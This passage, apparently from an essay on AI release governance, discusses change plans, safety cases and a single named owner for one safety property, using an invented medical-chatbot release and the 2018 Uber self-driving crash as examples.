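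A narrower version seems practical, in which a lab writes a plan for one property of one product, such as safe dosing in the medical chatbot, and lists the routine changes that need only the agreed tests. Any other change would go to the property's owner. Under such a plan, the new reward signal in the April 2025 update to GPT-4o would probably have gone to a person for review, unless someone had already listed user ratings as a routine source of training. This partly answers DORA's findings against outside approval, because reviewers approve a type of change once and each change of that type doesn't have to wait in a queue. But a lab that authorises its own plan can rewrite it the week before a launch, which a company regulated by the FDA can't do.

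### Safety cases and their assumptions

A change plan covers the changes a company expects to make, while a safety case can help with changes in circumstances, including ones the company didn't cause. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes a safety case as a step-by-step argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer writes it, someone else reviews it, and the decision-maker then reads it. The starting assumption is that the system is unsafe, so a missing argument counts against release.

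A safety case states an objective, such as keeping the yearly chance of a catastrophe below a set number, and gives arguments and evidence that the system meets it. It also defines a scope, the conditions under which the argument holds, which is the most useful part for a lab that releases small updates. In the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, the scope covers a year of improvements to prompts and tools, and further training that uses roughly a tenth of the computing used to train the original model. Once the system goes beyond that scope, the developer has to write a new safety case.

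Four updates that each use 3% of the original computing add up to 12%, and the old safety case no longer applies, even though each update was small. Counting updates together restores the ownership that is lost when people keep relying on an old approval after the reasons for it have gone. This works only if someone keeps the running total, so each assumption needs an owner too. For example, a pharmacist might be responsible for the assumption that all of a chatbot's users are adults, and would need to hear about any plan to change that.

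Safety cases are long, and reviewing one properly takes experts that a lab may not have. Critics argue that safety cases can create false confidence, because a persuasive document is easier to produce than a sound one. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners in industries that use them think they do. Nuclear power and aviation change their systems far less often than an AI lab does, and a lab that had to rewrite a 100-page safety case every two weeks would soon copy most of it from the previous version.

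### One release with six changes

The lab with the medical chatbot is preparing a release for June. (The figures here are invented and ignore test error.) The owner of safe dosing tests each version on the same set of questions and counts the dangerous answers. The version fully reviewed in January gave dangerous answers to 1.0% of the questions, and the version now in use gives them to 1.3%. A new version may be no more than 0.5 percentage points worse than either.

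The lab's change plan lists three kinds of routine change: retraining on updated information about medicines, prompt edits that affect only the length of answers, and changes to how long the model reasons before it replies. The lab's safety case assumes that every user is an adult and that a pharmacist checks any dose the chatbot calculates.

| Change | Effect on dangerous answers (points) | Decision record | Change plan | Safety case |
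|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain on new medicines data | −0.1 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Make the tone warmer | +0.1 | Pass | Review | Pass |
| Shorten the answers | +0.1 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Turn on the dose function for everyone | +0.1 | Stop | Review | Stop |
| Reduce the default reasoning time | +0.1 | Pass | Stop | Pass |
| Admit users aged 13 to 17 | 0 | Pass | Review | Stop |

Every change passes both comparisons when tested alone. With all six included, 1.7% of answers are dangerous, slightly more than the separate effects add up to, because shorter answers leave out some of the warnings that should go with a calculated dose. The owner holds the release because this rate is 0.7 percentage points higher than the January version's. A lab that compared it only with the current version would release it, because that difference is just 0.4 points. The owner would need about 4,300 questions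 for each version to detect a rise from 1.0% to 1.7% four times out of five.

She then reviews each change. The approval for the dose function covered a pilot that ended in May, and turning the function on for everyone would also remove the pharmacist's check. The change in reasoning time is on the plan's list, but the team ran 200 test questions instead of the agreed number, so it has to run the test again. Admitting teenagers doesn't affect the score because all the questions are about adults. Only the safety case and the change plan show that the test is irrelevant to teenagers.

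That leaves three changes. The new data and the shorter answers can go out at once, and their effects roughly cancel. The warmer tone isn't on the list, so it goes to the owner, who finds a small effect on dosing and approves it. The chatbot is now at about 1.4%, and she has to stop the next release if it adds more than 0.1 points. Someone will have to make the chatbot safer before the product team can add much more.

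Still, nobody has checked how the warmer chatbot talks to a person who is thinking about suicide, because she owns dosing and nobody is responsible for self-harm. No column in the table would reveal this. A role-responsibility diagram might, if someone checked it for missing tasks, but it would have to include self-harm.

### The risks of naming one person

The Uber crash shows how a named person can end up with the blame for a whole system's failure. In 2018, one of the company's self-driving test cars killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software kept reclassifying her and lost track of her path each time, so it warned the safety driver too late. Uber had turned off the car's automatic braking and did little to check that the driver was paying attention. She wasn't, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally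 liable, and the company settled with the victim's family.

The driver was clearly at fault, but as Ryan and colleagues point out, other people's poor work had made her job harder. The owner of safe dosing could find herself in a similar position if the lab gave her bad tests and two days to read the results. A decision record would give her some protection by showing what evidence she had and whom she warned. Ryan and colleagues think that setting out everyone's role beforehand also protects people by letting them show that they did their part with care. If she had been careless, the record could be the main evidence against her. That is fair, but it might make good candidates reluctant to take the job.

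Ryan and colleagues argue that an organisation that can't tell who did what can't learn from its mistakes. This is partly why they reject the view, held by some philosophers, that it can be better to leave responsibility unclear so that nobody gets blamed unfairly. Their argument seems right for decisions to release a product. The users who got the wrong dose are also owed an explanation, and "we made the wrong call" doesn't explain much.

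Staff may stop reporting mistakes if every report leads to someone being named. Safety engineers try to prevent this with a "just culture", in which staff can report incidents without fear of blame. A lab could do the same by keeping incident reports separate from decision records and promising not to punish honest errors. The promise has limits, because a court or a regulator can demand both sets of documents. But leaving names out doesn't guarantee candour. One analysis that Ryan and colleagues cite found that Uber's staff felt discouraged from raising safety concerns, even though the company had not been eager to name the people responsible.

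A single owner can also become a bottleneck. If the pharmacist is ill in the week of a launch, the lab will either wait for her or go ahead without her, so she needs a deputy with the same powers. Owning a property takes less time than approving every change, particularly if a change plan settles the routine ones. Ownership is harder under continuous deployment, where changes go out all day and the lab may never have a complete candidate to test. She would have to set the tests and limits in advance, let software stop any change that failed, and spend her time on the running total.

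All of this depends on whether the owner can stop a release, which the OpenAI testers who disliked the April 2025 update could not do. One test of her power is what happens when she says no. If the release software won't continue without her approval, someone has to overrule her openly. If her refusal is only a message in a channel, a busy launch team can miss it or treat it as advice. And if the chief executive can overrule her in a phone call while her name stays on the record, she will have to answer for someone else's decision.
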